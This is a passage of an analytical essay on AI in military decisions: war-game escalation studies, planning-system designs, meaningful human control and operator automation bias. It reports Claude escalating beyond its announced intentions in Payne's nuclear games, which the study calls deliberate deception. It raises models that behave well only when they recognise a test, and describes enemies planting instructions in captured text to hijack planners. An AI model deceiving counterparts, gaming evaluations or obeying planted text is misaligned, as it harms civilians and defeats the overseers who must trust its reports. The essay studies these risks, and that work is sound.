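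Llama 3.1 chose civilian targets in about two-thirds of the simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Yet GPT-4o had refused 98.8% of the unlawful requests from Mavi and colleagues and had tied for the top score on ARMOR. A buyer who had read only those two results would probably not have expected it to choose civilian targets so often.

Part of the contrast comes from the number of choices in each simulation. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 0.6% of its choices, which is no worse than its failure rate on single requests. A pass mark that sounds strict for a single question can therefore be far too low for a deployment with many choices. For example, a system that chooses lawfully 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one unlawful choice in 100 independent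 choices.

Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The simulated wars may also have been getting worse, which could lead models to choose riskier strikes on dual-use targets but would not excuse a strike on a purely civilian target. The study used older models, and its casualty figures are rough, so it is better evidence that behaviour can change during a task than of how often current models' behaviour would change in this way.

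*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that refusals may not persist over many turns, or when a system has more autonomy. A model that could tell a test from a real operation might also behave well only in the test. Lettered answers, countries called "Nation A" and fixed menus of actions would make many of these tests easy to recognise. A convincing test would have to look like the model's ordinary work, with the same reports, interruptions and missing data.

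### From triage to the use of force

In the Moment's results show that engineers can measure some of the ways people differ and steer software towards them. Researchers could use the same method with naval officers by giving them invented encounters with boats, scoring how they trade the ship's safety against the risk to civilians, and checking whether software steered towards those scores decides new encounters as the officers would.

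The numbers from triage can't be applied to the boat, though. A triage scenario specifies who is hurt and how badly, whereas the main uncertainty about the boat is who is in it. Attackers may pose as fishermen, a kind of deception that medics don't face from patients. Firing is also irreversible, unlike the order of treatment, which a medic can often change after a few minutes. There is also less room for personal style in deciding whether to fire. Two medics may reasonably differ over whom to treat first, but an officer who is unusually relaxed about civilian deaths is a poor model for the software.

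Civilian results have a similar problem, because models choose differently in different settings. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models facing losses gambled less in geopolitical scenarios than in civilian ones. In three geopolitical scenarios in English, where the options ranged from negotiating to escalating, they picked the most escalatory option once in more than 700 decisions. In Drinkall's simulations, where the options included air strikes, all three models chose civilian targets in some runs. A model's score on civilian or even diplomatic questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would choose targets.

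Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests should cover the model together with its data, the screen, the operator, the chain of command and the pace of work. In the patrol case, testing the model alone would miss both an operator who accepts its advice at the end of a 12-hour watch and one who catches its mistakes.

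## Can a machine reason about an adversary without escalating a conflict?

Real crews react to what a patrol vessel does, but the calculations so far treated the people in the unknown boat as either hostile or harmless, with behaviour the vessel could not change. Strategic reasoning takes their reactions into account. It requires estimating what the other side wants, predicting how it will respond to each possible action, and having some idea of what it will conclude from that action.

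### Warning shots and best responses

The expected-loss formula for weighing values needs one extra term to cover the other side's reply:

L(a) = Σₛ P(s) × H(a, r(a, s), s)

Here, a is the patrol vessel's action, s is the kind of crew in the boat, r(a, s) is the reply expected from that crew, and H is the resulting harm. The vessel's best response is the action with the lowest L, given those expected replies.

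Suppose the boat is 30% likely to be hostile and every death except an attacker's counts equally. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) Firing at once has an expected loss of 2.8 lives, and holding fire 3. A third policy is to fire a warning shot and attack only if the boat keeps coming. If 9 in 10 harmless crews turn away at the warning and 2 in 10 attackers give up, then out of 100 such boats, 7 harmless ones and 24 hostile ones keep coming. A boat that ignores the warning is therefore 77% likely to be hostile, and the expected loss under this policy is 0.28 lives.

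Suppose the attackers learn this policy. Nine in 10 of them turn away at the warning, wait for the vessel to stand down, and then get through by another route. Only 3 hostile boats in the 100 now ignore the warning, along with the same 7 harmless ones, so a boat that keeps coming is 30% likely to be hostile, the same probability as before the warning shot. The expected loss rises to 2.98, slightly more than the loss from firing at once.

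The vessel could respond by following every boat that turns away, but the attackers would then look for a way around this. In game theory, two policies are in equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. A system that has learned the best response to last month's attackers may be far from an equilibrium, so the attackers have good reason to try new tactics.

The calculation also assumes that attackers want to reach the ship. They might instead want a video of a navy vessel killing a fisherman, and pay a real one to steer straight at it. The vessel could correctly estimate that the crew was probably harmless and fire a warning shot, but still end up killing the fisherman if he was frightened and failed to turn.

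Threats work only if the other side believes them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make a threat more believable by restricting their own future options. Automation is one way to do this. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites recent experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But if nobody can call off an automated response, nobody can stop one triggered by a false alarm.

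### Winning a fight, planning one and deciding whether to fight

Software can be very good at fighting without being able to judge whether a fight is necessary. Air-combat agents are the clearest example. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. An agent tries manoeuvres in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for results such as getting behind the opponent, and a penalty for results such as being hit. After each batch of fights, the training software adjusts the agent's neural network to make rewarded manoeuvres more likely.

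In a 2020 DARPA competition, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights. The simulator gave the agent the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate with its sensors. DARPA and the US Air Force later used machine-learning agents to fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice fights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A.

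These agents do a limited kind of strategic reasoning, since they learn which manoeuvres work against an opponent who reacts. But in training the other aircraft is always an enemy, and the reward never depends on whether the fight should have happened. An agent trained this way could not have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, who needed to know whether the aircraft on their screens were hostile.

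A planning aid works on a longer timescale, generating and comparing courses of action, the military term for alternative plans to carry out a mission. Deciding whether to carry out the mission at all is a third task, which depends on political aims and on what the other government will do next. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability at the others.

### How a planning system would work

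Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out a design for the South Korean military. One of them is an officer at the defence ministry. The design follows the steps that a human staff would take:

1. A language model reads the order from headquarters and extracts the assigned task, its purpose and any implied tasks. If the order is to take a hill, securing the road to it may be an implied task.
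2. Other models process images, speech, written reports and sensor data, and the system combines the results with maps of terrain and weather.
3. The system draws a map of enemy forces. It begins with the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and adjusts this pattern to the actual terrain. It then adds units that observers have seen, and a generative model estimates where the unseen ones are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.
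4. The system generates possible enemy plans and ranks them by likelihood and threat.
5. It generates several friendly plans that fit the mission and the available forces.
6. A simulated battle tests each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan. The system then compares the friendly plans on their chance of success, expected losses and reliability.
7. The system recommends a plan and explains its reasons, and the commander decides.

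The commander decides at the last step, after the software has made many smaller judgements. If it has put an artillery unit behind the wrong hill, every simulated battle repeats the mistake. The dashed lines help only if the commander looks at the map as well as the ranking.

Testing each plan against only the most likely enemy plan also leaves out much of what makes a problem strategic. An enemy that knows the system was trained on its doctrine can depart from that doctrine. A plan that beats the most likely enemy plan may lose badly to the second most likely, so a staff would want to see how each plan does against several. Because headquarters sets the mission, the system can report that every plan would bring heavy losses but does not evaluate whether to attack.

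Park and colleagues do not report testing the full system. They consider a fully autonomous version a significant challenge at present, and say that human commanders must always have final authority.

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) put the human check at a different point. In their design for the Brazilian armed forces, a coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, and a human must approve any recommendation that could affect a weapon. The agents may suggest countermeasures, such as a change of course, but may not carry out an attack. This design has no prototype either.

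The Brazilian proposal focuses more on deception aimed at the planner itself. An enemy could plant text in a captured document or radio message, and the software could then treat that text as an instruction. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on systems of cooperating agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time. They recommend keeping untrusted data separate from commands and authenticating the source of every command. An approval gate alone would not be enough, because a person could approve a recommendation without knowing that the enemy had shaped it.

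### Ten steps in 90 seconds

Two automated forces can escalate a conflict even if each follows a simple rule that looks reasonable on its own. Suppose two rival navies have automated patrol groups in the same strait. Their possible actions form a ladder of ten steps, from shadowing the other side (step 1), through firing a warning shot (step 4) and firing at a vessel (step 7), to attacking a port with missiles (step 10). Each group responds to the other's last action within 10 seconds by going one step higher. The ladder and the response time are illustrative.

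The first group begins by shadowing the second. The two groups then take turns replying, going up one step every 10 seconds. They exchange warning shots at 30 and 40 seconds, and one of them fires at a vessel at 60. The ninth reply, at 90 seconds, is the attack on the port, even though neither navy wanted it and neither system malfunctioned.

The result changes if the designers add a pause or a ceiling:

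| Limit | Highest step | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 seconds |
| One extra 5-minute pause, before step 5 | 10, unless someone intervenes | 6.5 minutes |
| An extra 5-minute pause before every step from 5 upwards | 10, unless someone intervenes | 31.5 minutes |
| Neither group may go above step 5 | 5 | 40 seconds |
| Only the group that moved first may not go above step 5 | 6 | 50 seconds |

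A pause changes the outcome only if people use the time, for instance to telephone the other navy. A ceiling needs no human action, and in this example it stops the escalation even if only one group has it, because the other group only ever goes one step higher. However, the two groups would keep exchanging attacks at steps 5 and 6 every 10 seconds until someone stopped them. The limited group would always give the weaker reply, so its commanders would be under pressure to raise the ceiling. An opponent that knew about the ceiling could also go straight to step 7, although the simple rule in this example does not allow that.

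Even if the rule were changed so that each group only matched the other's last act, errors could still escalate the conflict. Without errors, the groups would stay at step 1. But suppose that one reply in ten overestimates the other side's act by one step, perhaps because a sensor mistakes a flare for a shot, and none underestimates it. The groups would then climb nine steps in 90 replies on average, or 15 minutes. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar process among human leaders, who misread each other's defensive moves as hostile and respond in kind.

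A system capable of strategic reasoning would foresee where the exchange was going and perhaps stop early. It might instead predict that the other side would back down at step 6, and so go to step 7 itself to make sure. If both systems reasoned like that, looking ahead would make them escalate faster.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have studied this kind of prediction by having language models play national leaders. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the study's design. Copies of one model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points: a neutral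 situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times.

All five models escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most. All five are now several generations old.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed with the details of the scenario. According to Payne, the models also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to predict what a particular opponent will do.

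Payne's own experiment tested that ability more directly. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

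One side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were lesser choices that became all-out war through the game's random accidents, which raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. One of these choices was described in the model's output as "strictly limited to military targets". A commander's limited strike could escalate a conflict in the same way if a missile goes astray.

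Nuclear threats usually did not make the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. In roughly 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The models' predictions were often good but failed at the most important moments. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Before one of these escalations, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted a lesser move.

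Claude's announcements also became unreliable once the stakes rose. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne calls this deliberate deception and quotes the model's written reasons for it. The mismatch is well documented, but a model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of how it produced the choice. An opponent who relied on the announcements would be in the same danger whether or not the mismatch was deliberate.

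### Did the prompts produce the results?

Critics can object that the rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. The scenarios also pushed players towards escalation. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other faced "total annihilation". Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

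A test without these incentives produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each question was separate, and there were no points to win. The researchers asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model. A share of answers isn't comparable with a share of whole games, and most of the models were different, but the contrast suggests that the test's set-up matters a great deal.

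Elbaum and Panter deliberately changed the prompt when they reran part of the Rivera war game with one small model, Mistral 7B. Telling the model to think about de-escalation in fewer than 50 words before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their score measures only escalation, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well, and they acknowledge that the game did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims.

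*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, while a prompt that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so the result provides little evidence about readiness to use force.

The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate and for which a launch guaranteed victory. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 recommended one in at least 93% of runs in every language, so translating the prompt is not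 a general safeguard.

In a follow-up test on the same scenario, Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when it was instructed to reason entirely in English. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Few users would expect an instruction about the language of reasoning to change the advice that much.

So the critics are right that prompts shape the results, and a figure such as 95% is a poor guide to how often a model would escalate in a real crisis. But this should not reassure anyone who wants to use such a model, because somebody will have to write the prompt then too, probably in a hurry, and events will create some of the same pressures. The patrol vessel has a deadline because the boat will reach the supply ship in 100 seconds. An enemy can create other pressures, for example by announcing an ultimatum.

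Prompts also don't explain all of the variation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked models each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but consistent answers are not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

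The choice also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, which a good adviser should take into account. It may also reflect a stereotype in the training data, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A planner using such a model to predict an enemy's next move could therefore expect a nuclear threat mainly because of the enemy's name.

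### Games without consequences, and human players

A model may act more recklessly in a simulated war if the text looks like a game. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so the models' launch rates come from a setting that removed one of their safeguards. A model inside a real planning system might refuse more often. But it might also be given the decision abstractly, as one numbered option among several, in which case the game would be a fair imitation.

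An officer in an exercise knows that the consequences aren't real, and would behave differently in a war partly out of fear, whereas a language model receives text in both cases. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack an equivalent. If he is right, higher stakes would make people more careful but would not have the same effect on a model. This is only a hypothesis, because no experiment can put a model in charge of a real nuclear crisis.

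People escalate too, in games and in real wars, so a model's escalation proves little without a human comparison. Most of these studies don't have one. Payne's players were all models, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* lists expert answers to the same scenarios as future work. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, which makes their study more useful on this point than several larger and newer ones, but the models they tested are out of date.

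History is also an imperfect benchmark for the models in Payne's games, which used nuclear weapons almost every time. Leaders have avoided nuclear war for about 80 years, but they have rarely faced crises as extreme as the ones in which his scenarios begin. Payne also notes that we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

Even if models escalated no more often than people, replacing people with them could be dangerous. Human officers differ, and one may stop what another has started. A navy that installed the same model on 50 vessels would repeat any misjudgement of the enemy on all of them. Software also responds faster than people, which leaves less time to notice the mistake. A fair test would give officers and models the same crisis, information and time limits, and measure both how far they escalated and whether they achieved their aims.

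### What controls weapons today

No armed force has publicly acknowledged a weapon controlled by software that reasons about an adversary's intentions in this broad sense. The learned agents flew the X-62A in practice fights, and the two planning systems described above are designs on paper. The Russian and Ukrainian drones that reportedly select their own targets do so by recognising objects, which does not require predicting what the enemy will do next.

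Language models have come closer to combat as advisers. Anthropic's Claude, working within the US military's Maven Smart System, was one of the language models that helped to prioritise targets in the war in Iran, according to a March 2026 Washington Post report that Park and colleagues cite. Ranking targets does not require predicting how the enemy will respond to losing them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons.

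A system that only advises can still influence a decision. If a planning system gives a captain three ranked options that all begin with gunfire, it has narrowed her choice before she approves anything.

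## What makes human control meaningful, and can people exercise it at machine speed?

A captain who approves one of three plans that software has ranked is in the loop, but she may not know why the software ranked them that way or what it left out. People who call for meaningful human control are trying to specify what else she needs, but they disagree about whether she has to judge each attack or can set limits beforehand. This disagreement matters most when there is little time to decide.

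### From a campaign demand to two conditions

In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed a government promise that weapons would always be under human control, but complained that nobody had defined that control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors.

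Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack and listed three minimum requirements. The people responsible must have information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

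Ministers had a looser idea of control. In June 2013 one told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run automatically, but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters was not enough. Somebody sets some limits for every weapon, so requiring only limits would rule out almost no weapons.

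As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Two governments could then both support meaningful human control while one meant control over each attack and the other meant control over the weapon in general.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. The two philosophers started from an account of when people are responsible for their own actions, and adapted it to actions that people carry out through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

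- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

Suppose someone in the unknown boat holds up a child. The commander would see this as a reason not to fire. If the patrol vessel checks only speed, heading, distance and silence, it will fire anyway, and tracking fails. An operator who sees the child and stops the shot can make up for what the software lacks.

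Tracing could fail even though many people contributed to the shot, if none of them understood enough to be in control of it. The programmer may not have known that the vessel would patrol near a fishing harbour. The commander may not have known that the software counted silence as a sign of hostility, and the operator may have had three seconds to look.

Under the tracing condition, the person held responsible must have been able to change the outcome. A navy can easily meet this condition in name only, because it can always name an operator. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) warn in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that an operator who lacked time and information can become a scapegoat for faults in the design.

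### Four requirements that an inspector could check

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why being in the loop is not enough. An operator may lack information or options, be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or not appreciate what the system can really do. These failings suggest four requirements, which a navy could test before it sent the patrol vessel out:

| Requirement | A possible test in the patrol case |
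|---|---|
| Knowledge | Shown 20 recorded approaches, the operator can predict which boats the vessel will flag and explain the likely mistakes |
| Time | Logs show how many seconds the operator had after the last piece of evidence arrived |
| Authority | The operator can refuse to fire without asking anyone, and has done so in exercises without being penalised |
| Ability to stop | A stop order sent at the last permitted moment prevents the shot, including in trials with a jammed link |

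A system could pass three of these tests and still not be under meaningful human control. An operator with plenty of time and a working stop button has little control if she doesn't know that the software ignores white flags.

The tests mostly concern the operator, but tracking also requires testing the whole arrangement. Engineers could replay the same approach twice, adding one morally important fact the second time, such as the child's presence. If neither the software nor the operator acts differently, the arrangement is not responding to the commander's reasons.

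Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures for such trials: whether people felt in control, whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation, and whether they afterwards judged the decisions ethically appropriate. The feeling of control is the weakest measure on its own, because an operator who trusts a faulty system may still feel in control of it.

### Judging each attack or setting limits beforehand

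Supporters of control over each attack want a person to decide close to the moment of firing, when the facts are known. In the patrol case, the operator could call the supply ship and learn that it had asked for a boat to collect a sick sailor. An officer who wrote the limits the evening before couldn't have known this, because the sailor was still healthy then.

Supporters of exercising control beforehand point out that the officer, like a commander choosing weights, has more time to think than the operator. The officer can look at fishing patterns and restrict the vessel to an area, a set of hours and a kind of target. Those limits also still apply when the enemy jams the link.

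Van Diggelen and colleagues call these real-time control and prior control. They recommend using both, with people making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust the plan at the last minute. This is sensible, but last-minute adjustment requires a communications link, so the plan must also specify what the vessel does without one.

The difference is partly in how long a person's judgement has to stay valid. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 pilots who have lost contact with headquarters. They assess the threat and the risk to civilians, then decide to launch missiles that adjust their own route to a hardened building. Their judgement only has to stay valid until the missiles arrive, and the building can't move. The judgement behind an order that lets the patrol vessel fire on any fast, silent boat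 until morning has to stay valid for ten hours, in water that anyone may enter.

Limits on where a weapon operates and what it targets can make it safer to rely on a human judgement for a long time. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use its autonomous mode in open water, where targets are easier to identify and falling debris does less harm than in a harbour.

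A limit on place alone is weaker, because a commander can decide in the morning that a zone contains only enemy troops, but civilians may walk into it by noon. Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, writes that Azerbaijan set up zones in its 2020 war with Armenia where uncrewed weapons could engage without further human intervention. His article is one American officer's argument for using drones in swarms, and he doesn't report how often weapons in these zones fired without approval.

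Advance control also depends on how much the machine has to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a machine may carry out a moral decision people have made, but must not make one itself. They place a guided torpedo near the least problematic end of a range, because people have already chosen its target. A mine that explodes at the sound of a particular kind of ship is further along, as is an uncrewed vessel told to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat, which is almost exactly the case of the patrol vessel. They admit that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is unclear, and leave it to expert judgement.

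This suggests that limits set beforehand can be meaningful control if the commander can foresee nearly everything that will matter within them. If an important fact will probably become clear only at the scene, such as who is in the boat, a person needs to look before the weapon fires. Article 36 takes a similar position. It accepts that one attack may cover several objects, but argues that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration.

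### Eighty seconds for one boat, 16 for each of five

The unknown boat takes 200 seconds to reach the warning line, but the operator can't spend all of them thinking. An illustrative time budget looks like this:

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors confirm that the contact is a boat | 40 | 160 |
| The vessel relays the data to the operator | 20 | 140 |
| The vessel hails the boat and waits for an answer | 60 | 80 |
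| The operator judges | 80 | 0 |

Eighty seconds is enough time to study the camera image, check whether other nearby boats are behaving the same way and call the supply ship, but not to consult a lawyer or wake the captain.

If five boats approach at once, the operator has an average of 16 seconds for each. Even this assumes that the vessel confirms, relays and hails all five at the same time. If it had to hail them one after another, the hailing alone would take 300 seconds, and the boats would reach the ship before the vessel had finished.

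An average also hides how people would divide their time between boats. Suppose the operator needs 25 seconds to reach a judgement she can defend. She then judges three boats and has 5 seconds left for the other two. The vessel holds fire on those two if she is in the loop, but fires on them if she is on the loop. Those two attacks would be autonomous, because no person had judged either boat, but they would still officially be described as under human supervision.

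People also make worse judgements when rushed. In the earlier detection example, the software wrongly flagged about 100 harmless boats, and an operator who looked at each one mistook 5% of them for attackers. If haste raised that rate to 40%, she would approve fire on about 40 harmless boats instead of about 5, even with the same detector and approval button (these figures are again illustrative).

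People can exercise meaningful control when dealing with one small boat, but this becomes difficult when they must make many decisions at once. Against a supersonic missile, they may only be able to decide whether to switch the defence on and what limits to set.

### Do people follow the machine too readily?

The 80 seconds are useful only if the operator uses them to judge the boat for herself. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* says that following an AI's advice may save lives if the AI is better than people at the task, but that trusting it too much may lead to deaths if people would do better alone. An operator usually can't tell from one recommendation whether the AI or a person would do better.

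Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take such advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its wing and tail shape. Participants had 10 seconds in easier rounds and 7 in harder ones, so they worked faster than the operator with five boats. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

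People's likelihood of changing their answer after AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. The predicted chance was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with some and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice questions right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who takes advice from AI than of who relies on it too much.

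*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those rates cover all trials in these rounds, including the half or so in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences.

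This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. The statistical model accounted for the first two differences, but other differences between people who enter West Point and students in nine countries could also explain the result. Cadets answering a survey for a small course bonus are also under far less pressure than an operator who may be about to kill someone.

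The cadets appeared no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of automated advice. These percentages are probably far too high, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected good advice. The paper describes counting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 516 is nearly all of the easy trials in which cadets would have received AI advice, about 524 (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions).

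The same problem doesn't undermine the finding on wrong advice. Cadets started with more right answers, so they had more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, yet they did so less often.

In both experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice, which probably encouraged them to stand by their own view. Many real screens would show the operator a flagged boat and a recommendation together, so she might never form a separate opinion. The experiments also couldn't measure mistakes in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In the patrol case, an attacker could get through while the operator watched an empty list of alerts.

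People can defer to a machine even when they have no reason to think it is right. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from several people. Almost nobody chose person C without advice, but 35% did when the researchers said that an AI had identified C. Some explained that artificial intelligence doesn't make mistakes. Most participants still chose someone else, but human approval would be a poor safeguard if it failed a third of the time.

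A more accurate system may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and has had little practice in spotting incorrect ones.

### Vincennes and Lavender

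Distrust of an automated system can also kill people. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis system had classified correctly. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the system's output in favour of their own wrong judgement.

That reading assumes that the crew noticed the correct output and disbelieved it, but they may have missed or misread it during their gun battle. The remedy depends on which is true, because a crew that distrusts its display needs evidence that the display is reliable, while an overloaded crew needs fewer tasks. The crew of the USS Sides had no gun battle to fight and identified the airliner correctly, which suggests that workload mattered. The Vincennes crew had the authority and the ability to hold fire but lacked the knowledge they needed, even though it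 was in their own computer.

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli target-scoring database, is about how long operators have to review a strike. Early press reports said they had only seconds to decide. The Israeli military replied that a person must approve any destructive action. Both can be true, because a rule that requires approval doesn't specify how much time that person gets.

Researchers disagree about reports that AI left operators in Gaza only seconds to decide. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, accept that AI shortened decisions there from minutes or hours to seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the claim about operators having only seconds was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They address the controversy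 only in a footnote.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving operators more time to approve each attack might not have helped much. A commander who accepts a low confidence level has already decided to tolerate more mistakes, and an operator with ten minutes could still approve an attack that met the commander's standard. The failure would then lie in the limits set beforehand. Kahn and colleagues say of military AI generally that procedures requiring more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

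Records of how long each approval took, how often operators rejected a recommendation, and what confidence level commanders required would help to settle whether human control was meaningful. A high rejection rate would suggest that operators were checking the recommendations, but a low one could mean that the recommendations were good or that operators approved them without checking.

### Can routine deference weaken judgement?

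Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, argue that frequently deferring to software harms commanders even if the software is accurate. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by practice, so a commander who routinely accepts recommendations loses the habit of weighing things for herself, which Ringquist and Thompson call "moral deskilling".

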